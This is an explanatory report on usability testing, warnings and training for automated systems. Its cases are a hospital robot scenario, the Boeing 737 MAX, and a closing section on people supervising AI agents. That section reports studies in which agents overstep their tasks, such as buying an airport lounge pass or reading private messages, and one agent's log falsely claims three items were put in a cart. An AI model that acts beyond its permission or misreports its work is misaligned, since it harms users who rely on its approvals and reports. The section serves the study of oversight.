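The interviews matter because the same error can have different causes. In one of the FDA's examples, several people skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They had read the warning and knew about the infection risk, but said, "that's just not how I do it." Clearer wording wouldn't help them. The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable here, reasoning that further changes to the device or its instructions would probably achieve little. That seems a little hasty, since the developer could at least try packing a wipe with each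 needle.

When people fail a critical task, the FDA expects new test data showing that the developer's change worked, not just a promise to reword the instructions or add training.

### What 15 people can show

The 2016 edition of the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* set a general minimum of 15 participants for each distinct group of users, and more for some devices. Nurses and patients would count as separate groups if they did different things with the device. The minimum of 15 almost certainly still applies under the current edition, issued in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA's own list of changes covers only definitions, documentation and a deleted report outline. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations for testing as unchanged.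 Regulators outside the United States that follow the international usability standard, IEC 62366, don't specify a number of participants, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?*.

If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of 15 participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing the problem among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
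|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 people usually finds common problems but often misses rare ones. It misses even a problem that affects one user in ten about a fifth of the time. If a notice had ten separate problems that common, the test would have only about a 10% chance of finding them all.

The FDA relies partly on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who tested one piece of software on 60 people and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and always at least 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. These figures are probably too high, because a problem that all 60 people missed wouldn't count as known.

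The test can't measure an error rate. If two of 15 nurses stay in the robot's path, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 40%. If none do, it could still be as high as 18%. The formula also assumes that every user is equally likely to have the problem, but only people with poor eyesight might be unable to read a sign in small type. If the sample includes none of them, the test won't reveal the problem. The hospital can estimate each supervisor's catch rate from 30 staged failures, but a patient can see a new sign for the first time only once.

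The number of errors matters less than their cause. In another FDA example, three participants started to flush an infusion line while it was still attached to the patient. They blamed a confusing screen, and two participants who had made no error complained about it too. These complaints were reason enough to redesign the screen, whatever the true error rate.

### Who reads manuals, and what drivers believe

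In *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (2016), Alethea Blackler and colleagues report on questionnaires about household and personal products that 170 people completed over seven years. Most respondents didn't read the manuals, and younger and more educated people were especially unlikely to. Nurses may be more careful with hospital equipment than people are with household products, but a hospital shouldn't assume that they will read the manual.

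Cars are a better comparison because misunderstanding their automation can be fatal. *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) describes a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems. Nearly half of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, although Tesla's manual told drivers to keep them on. For each of the other names, a third or fewer thought so. Many respondents had never used the systems, so the survey mainly measured what the names suggested.

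In 2021, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the market research firm J.D. Power quizzed 4,000 car owners. Most thought that driver assistance made a car fully self-driving, according to Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021).

People who regularly use a partially automated system can still misunderstand its limits. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners who routinely used one of three systems. All three needed an attentive driver, yet 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users felt comfortable treating their car as self-driving. IIHS suspected that design and marketing contributed to the differences. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the groups also differed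 in age and sex, so the survey can't establish the cause.

The newest of these surveys, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,260 owners what their car's system did when they steered slightly within their lane. Ford and Nissan systems kept helping, while Tesla and General Motors systems stopped. Most owners of each make thought theirs kept helping. These owners were probably better informed than average, because the researchers had already excluded 1,491 people who couldn't find basic information in a picture of the dashboard.

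### Whether better information changes behavior

Teaching people about a system improves their knowledge, and sometimes their performance soon afterwards. In a 2019 experiment, Yannick Forster and colleagues gave 24 people an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or only general information before they used an automated car in a simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding of the system and how well they operated it. However, the groups were very small, and a researcher waited while each person in the manual group read the manual.

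Emphasis matters as well as accuracy. In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety described a partial automation system to 90 drivers under one of two invented names. Some heard mainly about what "AutonoDrive" could do, and others mainly about the limits of "DriveAssist". Everything they heard was true, but the AutonoDrive group expected more from the system and were more willing to do risky things while using it. This result concerns attitudes, and the drivers might have behaved differently after a month with the car.

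The 2024 IIHS survey gives some reason to doubt that correcting beliefs is enough. Owners watched videos of a drive past a pickup truck towing a trailer. Those whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would pass the truck hands-free, and 48% less likely when it was weaving. Yet most owners in both groups believed their systems allowed shared steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer when they would then have to switch the system back on. If so, months of using the car had shaped owners' habits more than what they knew about it. But owners reported only what they intended to do, and the cars were not assigned at random.

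Timing probably matters most. A post in Communications of the ACM describes research by Serge Egelman, who applied Wogalter's model to the security warnings that computer users dismiss. In a 2008 laboratory study, Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people simulated phishing messages, which lead to fake websites. When the browser blocked the page with a warning, 79% of people heeded it. Only one person heeded a milder warning that didn't block the page.

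The blocking warning was partly a protective device, since people had to act to get past it. The screen for sending the robots can do the same by requiring an answer to its question about wet floors. People can walk past a corridor notice without stopping, so the hospital should expect less from it.

### Whether warnings just shift the blame

Critics argue that a warning's main effect is to make accidents the user's fault, because a developer who knows about a hazard can print a warning and later point to it. The law has sometimes encouraged this. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of US liability law, a seller who gave a warning could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". Research on warnings gives little support for that assumption. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame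 for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.

The word "misuse" can have a similar effect. In a July 2026 survey covered by Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport specialists ranked drivers' misuse of assistance systems and distraction by in-car features as the biggest risks to road safety. The article includes a call for the systems to be "really explained to the end-user". Explanation is useful, but when around half of a product's regular users misunderstand it in the same way, the product and its advertising deserve at least as much attention as the users.

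Defenders of warnings reply that some risk always remains, and that people can't avoid a danger nobody has told them about. In a 1997 review, Eli Cox and colleagues pooled experiments that compared people who had seen a warning with people who hadn't, and found that warnings increased safe behavior. The 1998 successor to the 1965 Restatement also limits the legal problem by requiring a safer design instead of a warning where that design is reasonable and the warning would leave significant risk.

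The critics are right to object to warnings used in place of a feasible design change, and to general ones such as "always remain alert". Their argument is much weaker against a warning that tells people what to do, reaches them when they can do it, and has passed a test it could have failed. A developer willing to test a warning, and to change the machine if people can't follow it, isn't just preparing a legal defense.

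### A test plan for the robot notice

The hospital would first try drafts of both notices on five or six people at a time until new sessions reveal no more serious problems. The summative test then needs three groups of 15: ward staff, patients and visitors who can step aside, and patients who can't move quickly. The last group is separate because their instruction on the sign is different, which is to find an escort. The sample should include night staff, people with poor eyesight and people who read little English. Nobody who helped write the notices should take part.

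A week before the test, the staff notice goes up in its permanent place and the hospital gives any briefing it plans to give everyone. Testers then ask each nurse to push a dummy patient in a wheelchair to another ward, without mentioning robots. On the way, the nurse meets a robot set to brake late and stop one meter away, while a technician holds a separate stop button. Patients and visitors who can step aside pass the sign and meet the same robot a minute later. For patients who can't move quickly, the test ends at the ward exit, before any robot appears. Participants agree beforehand to a test of equipment in the corridors and learn its exact purpose afterwards.

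| Task | Who does it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Move the dummy patient and themselves out of the way (critical) | Staff | They start before the robot is three meters away, where it would normally slow down |
| Step aside (critical) | Patients and visitors who can | The same |
| Ask for an escort (critical) | Patients who can't move quickly | They ask before leaving the ward |
| Report the late stop | Staff | They call 5555 before the end of the shift |
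| Say who will stop a robot that misses someone | Staff | They know that the supervisor may not see it |

The notice passes if nobody fails a critical task for a reason that a better notice could fix. A more objective-looking pass mark, such as 13 out of 15, would let through a notice that had led two nurses to make the same avoidable mistake.

The picture of a collision on the robot's label needs a separate check, because people have to understand it without help. According to Wogalter and colleagues, as of 2002 the international standard required at least 67% of people to understand a safety symbol, and the American standard required at least 85%. The hospital could show the label to 50 people in a corridor and require 43 correct answers, which would meet the American standard. It should also reject any picture that several people take to mean the opposite, such as an invitation to touch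 the robot.

What to change after a failure depends on the interview.

| What the participant says | What to change |
|---|---|
| "I never saw a notice" | Move it to where staff collect their equipment |
| "I thought the supervisor would stop it" | Put that point higher and shorten the rest |
| "They always stop" | Show staff the late stops reported in their own corridors, and check the brochure for the same promise |
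| "I was in a hurry" | Keep robots out of corridors when staff are moving many patients |
| "I couldn't get out of the way" | Slow the robots down, or give patients a separate route |

The last two changes involve more than the notice, so the hospital and the developer have to make them together. After any change, new participants do the affected tasks, because the first group already knows what to expect.

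The test is also a rough check on the assumption that nine in ten people get out of a robot's way. If five of the 15 nurses were still in the robot's path when it stopped, the assumption would be seriously in doubt, because a result that bad would occur only about 1% of the time if the assumption were true. A perfect result would be less informative, because even if all 15 moved, the true share could be as low as 82%, which would mean about 0.33 collisions a year instead of 0.18.

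## When the materials are produced, from first concept to later updates

The final test of the notices about the robots may reveal that the robots move too fast for some patients. If the developer learns this a month before delivery, the hospital will already have planned its porters' shifts around the robots' speed, so the developer will probably print a bigger sign instead of slowing the robots down. A year earlier, it could have slowed them by changing a setting on a prototype.

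### Six stages

| Stage | Work on training and risk information | What should exist at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Name the users and describe the supervisor's job | A page that hospital staff have read and questioned |
| Hazard analysis | Record every risk that the safety plan leaves to a person | A cue, a time limit and a responsible person for each |
| Design | Draft the instructions and lessons and try them with prototypes | Drafts that users have misread and writers have corrected |
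| Validation | Test the final text and course with the finished product | Results for every critical task |
| Before release | Train and test the supervisors, and put up the notices | A list of people who have passed |
| After release | Revise when the product, its use or the evidence changes | Text and training that match the version in use |

At the concept stage, "one supervisor will answer 40 requests an hour from 20 robots and can't watch them all" is a better description than "a supervisor will monitor the fleet" because it includes the number of robots per supervisor. People can then object while that number can still change. The list of users should include people who never operate a robot, such as cleaners and visitors.

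During hazard analysis, engineers tend to write "operator intervenes" or "people keep clear" and move on. Each phrase describes a task that someone must do, so it belongs on a separate list used to prepare both the training needs analysis and the warnings. The list also makes it easier to spot tasks that nobody can do. For example, the hospital supervisor has 1.5 seconds to press stop after a robot fails to slow down, which isn't enough time to find that robot among 20. At this stage, the developer can still add an independent stopping device cheaply.

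The manual and software versions must match during validation, because testing last month's manual with this month's software produces evidence about a combination that no customer will receive.

Supervisors should finish their training in the last few weeks before release, because memory for procedures can fade within four months.

### Drafting early or late

To write an instruction, someone has to work out exactly what the user will do, and sometimes they find that no sensible instruction exists. Suppose a writer drafting the steps for checking the suggested answer "Path clear: continue" gets as far as "make sure nothing is in front of the wheels", then asks for a picture of the camera view and finds that the camera sits too high to show the wheels. Moving the camera takes an hour if the robot is still a drawing, but if 20 robots are already finished, it takes a technician several days,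 and the developer then has to test person detection again.

A writer who starts after the design is final will find the same problem but can only describe it. A warning such as "The camera does not show the area in front of the wheels" is accurate, but the supervisor still has to guess what is there.

Materials drafted early take more work to maintain because someone has to correct the text every time the screens change. Users may also learn from an old copy that nobody withdrew. Materials drafted late match the product and need less rewriting, so managers with a fixed writing budget prefer them.

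The developer can get most of the benefit of early drafts without writing everything twice. Writers should first cover the tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone, using plain text without screenshots. Translation, layout, filming and the chapters on routine cleaning can wait until the design stops changing.

### Training and aircraft certification

In aviation, regulators decide what training a new aircraft requires at about the same time as they approve its design. Since January 2014, European rules have required manufacturers to submit operational suitability data. According to the European Defence Agency (2025), the data have five parts, which cover training for pilots, cabin crew and maintenance staff, the qualification of simulators, and the list of equipment that may be out of order during flight. EASA approves the data as part of the type certificate, its approval of the design,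 and the certificate holder must keep them current.

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Flight Crew Data (CS-FCD)* (2018) requires the manufacturer of a new aircraft type to identify "training areas of special emphasis", the knowledge and skills needed to operate that aircraft safely. Airlines must cover these areas in their courses. The manufacturer also supplies a day-by-day course outline, which airlines should consider but don't have to follow. EASA's *CS-FCD Issue 2* (2021) expressly includes modifications to an existing aircraft, with their new systems, equipment and procedures.

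These rules go further than the international ones. When EASA proposed them, it noted that the international standard for certifying aircraft didn't require manufacturers to produce such data.

In the United States, a Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff evaluates each new or modified aircraft and publishes a report that airlines use to design their courses. FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the tests. In the simplest, pilots who know the older model take a flight check in it, then another in the new model without training on it. If they do well enough, the new model needs only light training. For larger differences, the board uses a procedure much like a summative test of the manufacturer's proposed course. It gives pilots the course, checks them, and has them fly a realistic trip with typical weather and air traffic control.

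The board can work while engineers are still testing the aircraft's reliability, but the FAA prefers that the board wait until they finish. If the board starts earlier, it may never see the final flight manual, and it may have to repeat its own tests if something fails in the engineers' tests.

The board uses five levels to express its conclusions about difference training, which covers only what has changed from a version the pilot already knows. The last column suggests equivalents for the hospital.

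| Level | Kind of difference | Minimum training | Possible change to the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small enough to learn by reading | A bulletin or revised manual page | The battery symbol changes color |
| B | Minor differences in systems or procedures | A lecture, video or computer course | Robots send a new type of request |
| C | Differences in how to use one system | Practice on a device that reproduces that system | The stop button moves to another screen |
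| D | Differences that affect several tasks together | A device that reproduces flight in real time | Supervisors drive robots through doorways while requests keep arriving |
| E | Differences that need a highly realistic setting | A full flight simulator or the aircraft | The robots begin to push beds with patients in them |

The board sets the training and testing levels separately. Airlines can use a more demanding method than the level requires, but not a less demanding one. Level E can lead to a separate license endorsement and is far more expensive than Level B, which needs no simulator.

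### Medical devices and chemical plants

Under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, instructions and training are part of the user interface, so a confusing manual is a design fault. The manufacturer has to specify early whether users will need either, then design and evaluate them along with the buttons and screens. But the standard applies to manufacturers, so it can't ensure that hospitals give their staff the training the manufacturer tested.

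US chemical plants have a check at the other end of the schedule. A 1992 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires a pre-startup safety review of new plants and of those with significant modifications. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm that:

- the equipment matches its design;
- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
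- every employee who will operate the process has completed training;
- in a new plant, someone has analyzed the hazards and dealt with the recommendations.

This makes training a condition of starting, and few other industries do so as explicitly. But the review comes too late to change the design, and managers are under pressure to sign because every day of delay costs money. Some may skip it. In 2005, staff at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit without the review that the company's own procedure required, one of many failures before an explosion that killed 15 people.

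A hospital could use the aviation levels to decide how much training an update needs. Under the medical-device standard, the developer would test the text and product together. A startup review would keep the robots parked until the supervisors were ready.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing decided how little training pilots should need for the 737 MAX years before its engineers had settled how the aircraft would behave. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

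The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and they changed how it handled near a stall, when the wings start to lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

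| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | Boeing agrees to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots can't fly both models interchangeably |
| November 1, 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" |
| June 7, 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function |
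| July 11, 2014 | Boeing announces that 737 NG pilots won't need a simulator course |
| May 10, 2015 | FAA training specialists disagree in an internal memo |
| March 30, 2016 | Boeing managers approve a more powerful MCAS, and Boeing asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| August 17, 2016 | The FAA provisionally sets difference training at Level B |
| March 8, 2017 | The FAA certifies the first MAX model |
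| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX |
| November 18, 2020 | The FAA clears the MAX to fly again, with simulator training |

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. The redesign of March 30, 2016, let it work at low speed as well and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. A few hours later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA to ask for the change to the manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot did.

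In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times, and the crew had never heard of MCAS.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft instead of teaching them system details. That principle is reasonable, and it is also why a ward notice is kept short. But the minutes from June 2013 record a different reason, that emphasizing MCAS as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In March 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the chief technical pilot, of fraud.

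Avoiding simulator training affected the manual and, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also limited some safety features, including a backup airspeed indicator that might have required simulator time. In July 2014 a colleague warned the technical pilot that younger pilots might lack a basic skill that a draft checklist relied on. "Probably true," the technical pilot replied, "but it's the box we're painted into". The committee put the possible cost of the Southwest contract at nearly $400 million, although that includes 115 aircraft Southwest had only an option to buy.

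Boeing's managers defended the aim of requiring little training on safety grounds. A pilot might fly the older model in the morning and the MAX in the afternoon, and is less likely to make a mistake if the two feel alike. FAA guidance also encourages manufacturers to give related aircraft common characteristics, so the aim was legitimate. Boeing's mistake was to promise customers the result of an evaluation two years before the FAA carried it out, which gave its staff a reason to play down anything that might change the result.

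In a May 2015 memo, FAA specialists listed six systems that might need more training. MCAS was not among them, and the agency later accepted that Boeing had resolved all six concerns. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS (DOT OIG, 2020). According to Courthouse News, the people responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general they did not know about it. The same office later concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, HSToday reported. If so, the process lacked a step for telling the people who approved the training about a design change.

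### Whether the pilots should have coped

Boeing assumed that crews would recognize a faulty MCAS as a runaway stabilizer, which they already trained for, and switch off the stabilizer's motor. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety told lawmakers that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

Some evidence supports this view. The night before that crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, switched off the motor and landed safely. But they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Ethiopia blamed MCAS in its final report on the second crash, released in December 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued the crew could have recovered by managing the problem well and using the existing procedures.

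The House committee relied heavily on the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds. The typical reaction time in Boeing's records was about four seconds, and one slow response can't establish how most pilots would do. But Boeing was relying on every crew, including the slow ones, and had evidence that a slow response could be fatal. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chair, told Congress in May 2019 that manufacturers who sell aircraft all over the world have to allow for the pilots who will actually fly them, which seems the right standard regardless of what a better crew might have done.

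### Training for the return to service

The FAA approved Boeing's new design on November 17, 2020, according to FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). MCAS now compares two sensors. FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020), dated one day before the approval, required every pilot to complete ground training and a session in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX. It also required recurrent training to cover additional topics.

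AIN (2020) reported that the draft had pilots see MCAS activate as the aircraft approached or entered a stall, then recover by hand. The sessions also covered a runaway stabilizer, trimming the aircraft with a hand wheel, and a false angle-of-attack reading at takeoff.

Pilots of the older 737 NG also got extra simulator training, because that model shares much of the MAX's warning, sensor and stabilizer systems (FAA). A careful review of the MAX had exposed the gap in their training. Regulators from several countries also tested the revised checklists together and found three areas to improve in the unreliable airspeed checklist (Federal Register, 2020).

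The pilots' union ALPA (2020) called the engineering fixes sound but was still reviewing the training. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification. If the staff were right, those tests are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary crew would respond.

Deciding on simulators so late also left too few of them. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots. If pilots trained in pairs for three hours and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, training them all would take more than 10 months.

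### Which updates need new instructions or training

Some updates need only a line in the release notes, and a hospital that called its supervisors in for every one would soon find them ignoring the invitations. An update needs new text or training if it changes any of the following:

- what someone has to notice, decide or do;
- how long they have to do it;
- the operating limits;
- how the system fails, or how often;
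- anything that a notice, label or lesson currently tells people.

Suppose the developer raises the robots' speed from 1 to 1.5 meters a second. A robot that fails to slow down three meters from a person now reaches them in two seconds instead of three. Even if the robot still takes half a second to stop, the supervisor has only half a second to press the button while keeping the one-second margin, down from 1.5 seconds. No course can train supervisors to react reliably in half a second, so the developer should reopen the hazard analysis before anyone writes a lesson.

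The person proposing an update should have to show that it doesn't affect training. European guidance takes this approach and assumes that design changes can affect the training data, as quoted in *Considerations Related to the Scope of Operational Suitability Data (OSD)*, a summary by the training company Sofema Online. US boards revise their requirements when an aircraft or the rules change, or when tests or experience in service reveal a need. For example, a draft revision of the 737 report adds the 737-7 and expands the areas of special emphasis (FAA).

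Small updates also add up. The FAA now tells boards to choose a comparison aircraft that lets them consider all the changes made over a design's life, as well as the most significant ones. A supervisor who returns from a year's leave may have missed six updates, each too small for its own lesson. The hospital should record the version on which each supervisor last trained and base difference training on that version.

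### Approving changes in advance

In an FDA predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device.

The plan also has to cover labeling. The FDA recommends that the first label tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, so they expect updates. After each change, the developer should revise the labeling to explain what changed and how well the device now performs, and the plan should describe how users will learn of the change. The 2022 law that authorized these plans also lets the FDA require the labeling users need to use the device safely as it changes, and notices to users if it stops working as intended.

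A promise that "users will receive a notification" is weak, because an email that arrives after the update is installed won't help a supervisor in the middle of a shift. The contract should let the hospital choose the installation date and delay any update that requires training until the supervisors have been trained.

### Learning from incidents

A report from one hospital should lead to better training at all of them. The developer receives the report, corrects the entry in the hazard record, finds the sentences and lessons that depend on it, and sends out the changes. If the problem could recur tomorrow, the developer should first send a short alert explaining what to do in the meantime.

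The alerts after the Lion Air crash show how little a bulletin may achieve. Boeing issued one on November 6, 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both described the symptoms and told pilots to use the existing procedure, but neither mentioned MCAS, which Boeing first named in a message to airlines on November 10. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash came four months after Boeing's bulletin. A test pilot had called the failure catastrophic, yet pilots were given a bulletin to read, which is Level A training.

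Defects in the product need the same treatment. On most MAX aircraft, the alert that warns pilots when the two angle sensors disagree didn't work, because Boeing had linked it to an optional display. Several Boeing employees knew, and some began to prepare a notice to customers, but Boeing never sent it. Boeing and the FAA don't consider the alert critical to safety. But a pilot who doesn't know that an alert isn't working may take its absence to mean that nothing is wrong.

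### A dated schedule for the robots

This schedule assumes that the developer starts in January 2027 and that the hospital wants the robots running on Monday, October 2, 2028, after the EU's AI requirements for machinery are due to apply.

| Date | Work | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Name every group of users and describe the supervisor's job | Hospital staff agree that one person can do it |
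| April 2027 | List every risk left to a person | Each has a cue, enough time and someone responsible |
| July 2027 | Try draft notices, screens and simulator exercises with a prototype | The developer has a fix for each serious problem |
| November 2027 | Repeat with the stopping device fitted | New sessions reveal no more serious problems |
| March 2028 | Freeze the design at software version 3.2 and finish the text and course | The text matches the product line by line |
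| April 2028 | Run the summative test with 45 people | Nobody fails a critical task for a reason the developer or hospital could fix |
| May to July 2028 | Fix what the test revealed and test again | The new results are as good as the first test required |
| August 28 to September 15, 2028 | Train and test the five supervisors | Enough have passed to cover every shift |
| September 18, 2028 | Put up the notices and brief the wards | Each ward manager has confirmed the briefing |
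| September 25, 2028 | Hold a startup review | Someone with the power to delay the start has signed |
| October 2, 2028 | Start the robots | |
| January 2029 | Compare staff reports with the expected failures | |

The three months from May to July leave time to act on a bad result from the April test, which would otherwise be a formality. A team in a hurry will want to cut these months, since nothing seems to happen in them if the test goes well.

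At a rate of one silent failure every 10 days, the hospital should expect about nine by the end of December. If failures happen at random, the chance of two or fewer is less than 1%. If staff have reported only two, then either most failures are going unnoticed or unreported, or the robots fail silently less often than the developer thought. The stopping devices' own records should help to show which explanation is right.

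### Signs that a project is late

A project can meet every engineering deadline and still be late with its training and instructions. The signs are usually visible months before release:

- The hazard record has "training" beside a risk, but no lesson covers it.
- Sales staff have told customers how long the course will take, and nobody has tried it on a trainee.
- Writers learn about design changes from the finished software.
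- The pictures in the manual come from an earlier version.
- The plan goes straight from the final test to release.
- The training equipment doesn't work properly. In February 2018, almost a year after the FAA certified the MAX, a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on one of its simulators near London.
- A month before the start, nobody can name the supervisors.

A hospital that sees several of these in August can postpone the opening, or start with five robots on one floor and a supervisor who has passed. Either is better than opening on time with untrained staff. Five robots would send about 10 requests an hour and have a silent failure about once every 40 days, so the supervisor would have far more time to watch each robot while the other staff finish their training.

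## Training and risk information for AI agents

The hospital can delay using its robots until their supervisors have passed a test, but most people who supervise AI agents never take one. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code, browsing the web or buying things. Anyone who installs an agent is both its supervisor and its end user, like a driver using partial automation. The EU's AI literacy duty is weak and does not extend to private customers.

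An AI agent's operating limits are much harder to state than a robot's. A robot's developer could test it on dry floors and state that limit, but an agent's developer can't list every shop, web page and request the agent will encounter. If a ward manager asks an agent to reorder gloves, it may also look through 40 web pages in a few minutes, far more than the manager has time to read. By the time a trainer has built a course around the agent's typical mistakes, a new version may make different ones.

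### Why people approve almost everything

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, which formally puts the user in the loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

The share of dangerous requests that people stop shows how careful they are better than their approval rate does, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. Anthropic measured this share with 1,053 paid professional testers by replacing the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about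 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was promoting a replacement. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so they may have cared less than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The fall to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached their 50th request, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

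Even so, the result is easy to understand. Suppose a programmer gets 100 requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds. Careful reading would take 33 minutes a day, or more than five hours for each dangerous request. On nine days out of ten, the programmer would find nothing and could have approved every request unread with the same outcome.

Programmers describe much the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because people tend to overstate their diligence. About three-quarters said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges,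 which is sensible if the request makes clear what the action will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script is approving whatever the script contains.

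Fatigue can't fully explain why people approve an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Those who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of these seven. The figure is about 32% if we exclude phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

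Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked unrequested actions about 20 percentage points less often than the group that decided each time. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they usually approved when asked. The comparison is slightly weaker because Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment.

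Supervision sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched a web agent deal with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden at the bottom of a page. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the design when supervising the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

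### Checking finished work

Some users let the agent finish and then check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web agent, each with 12 people. In the first, all the participants already knew about agents, yet 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log although the cart held only two.

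The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, so the interface could have a modest benefit that went undetected, but the extra confidence is worrying.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how checking fails. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. In one, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. The table covers the 71 attempts at these tasks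 that had a recorded outcome.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
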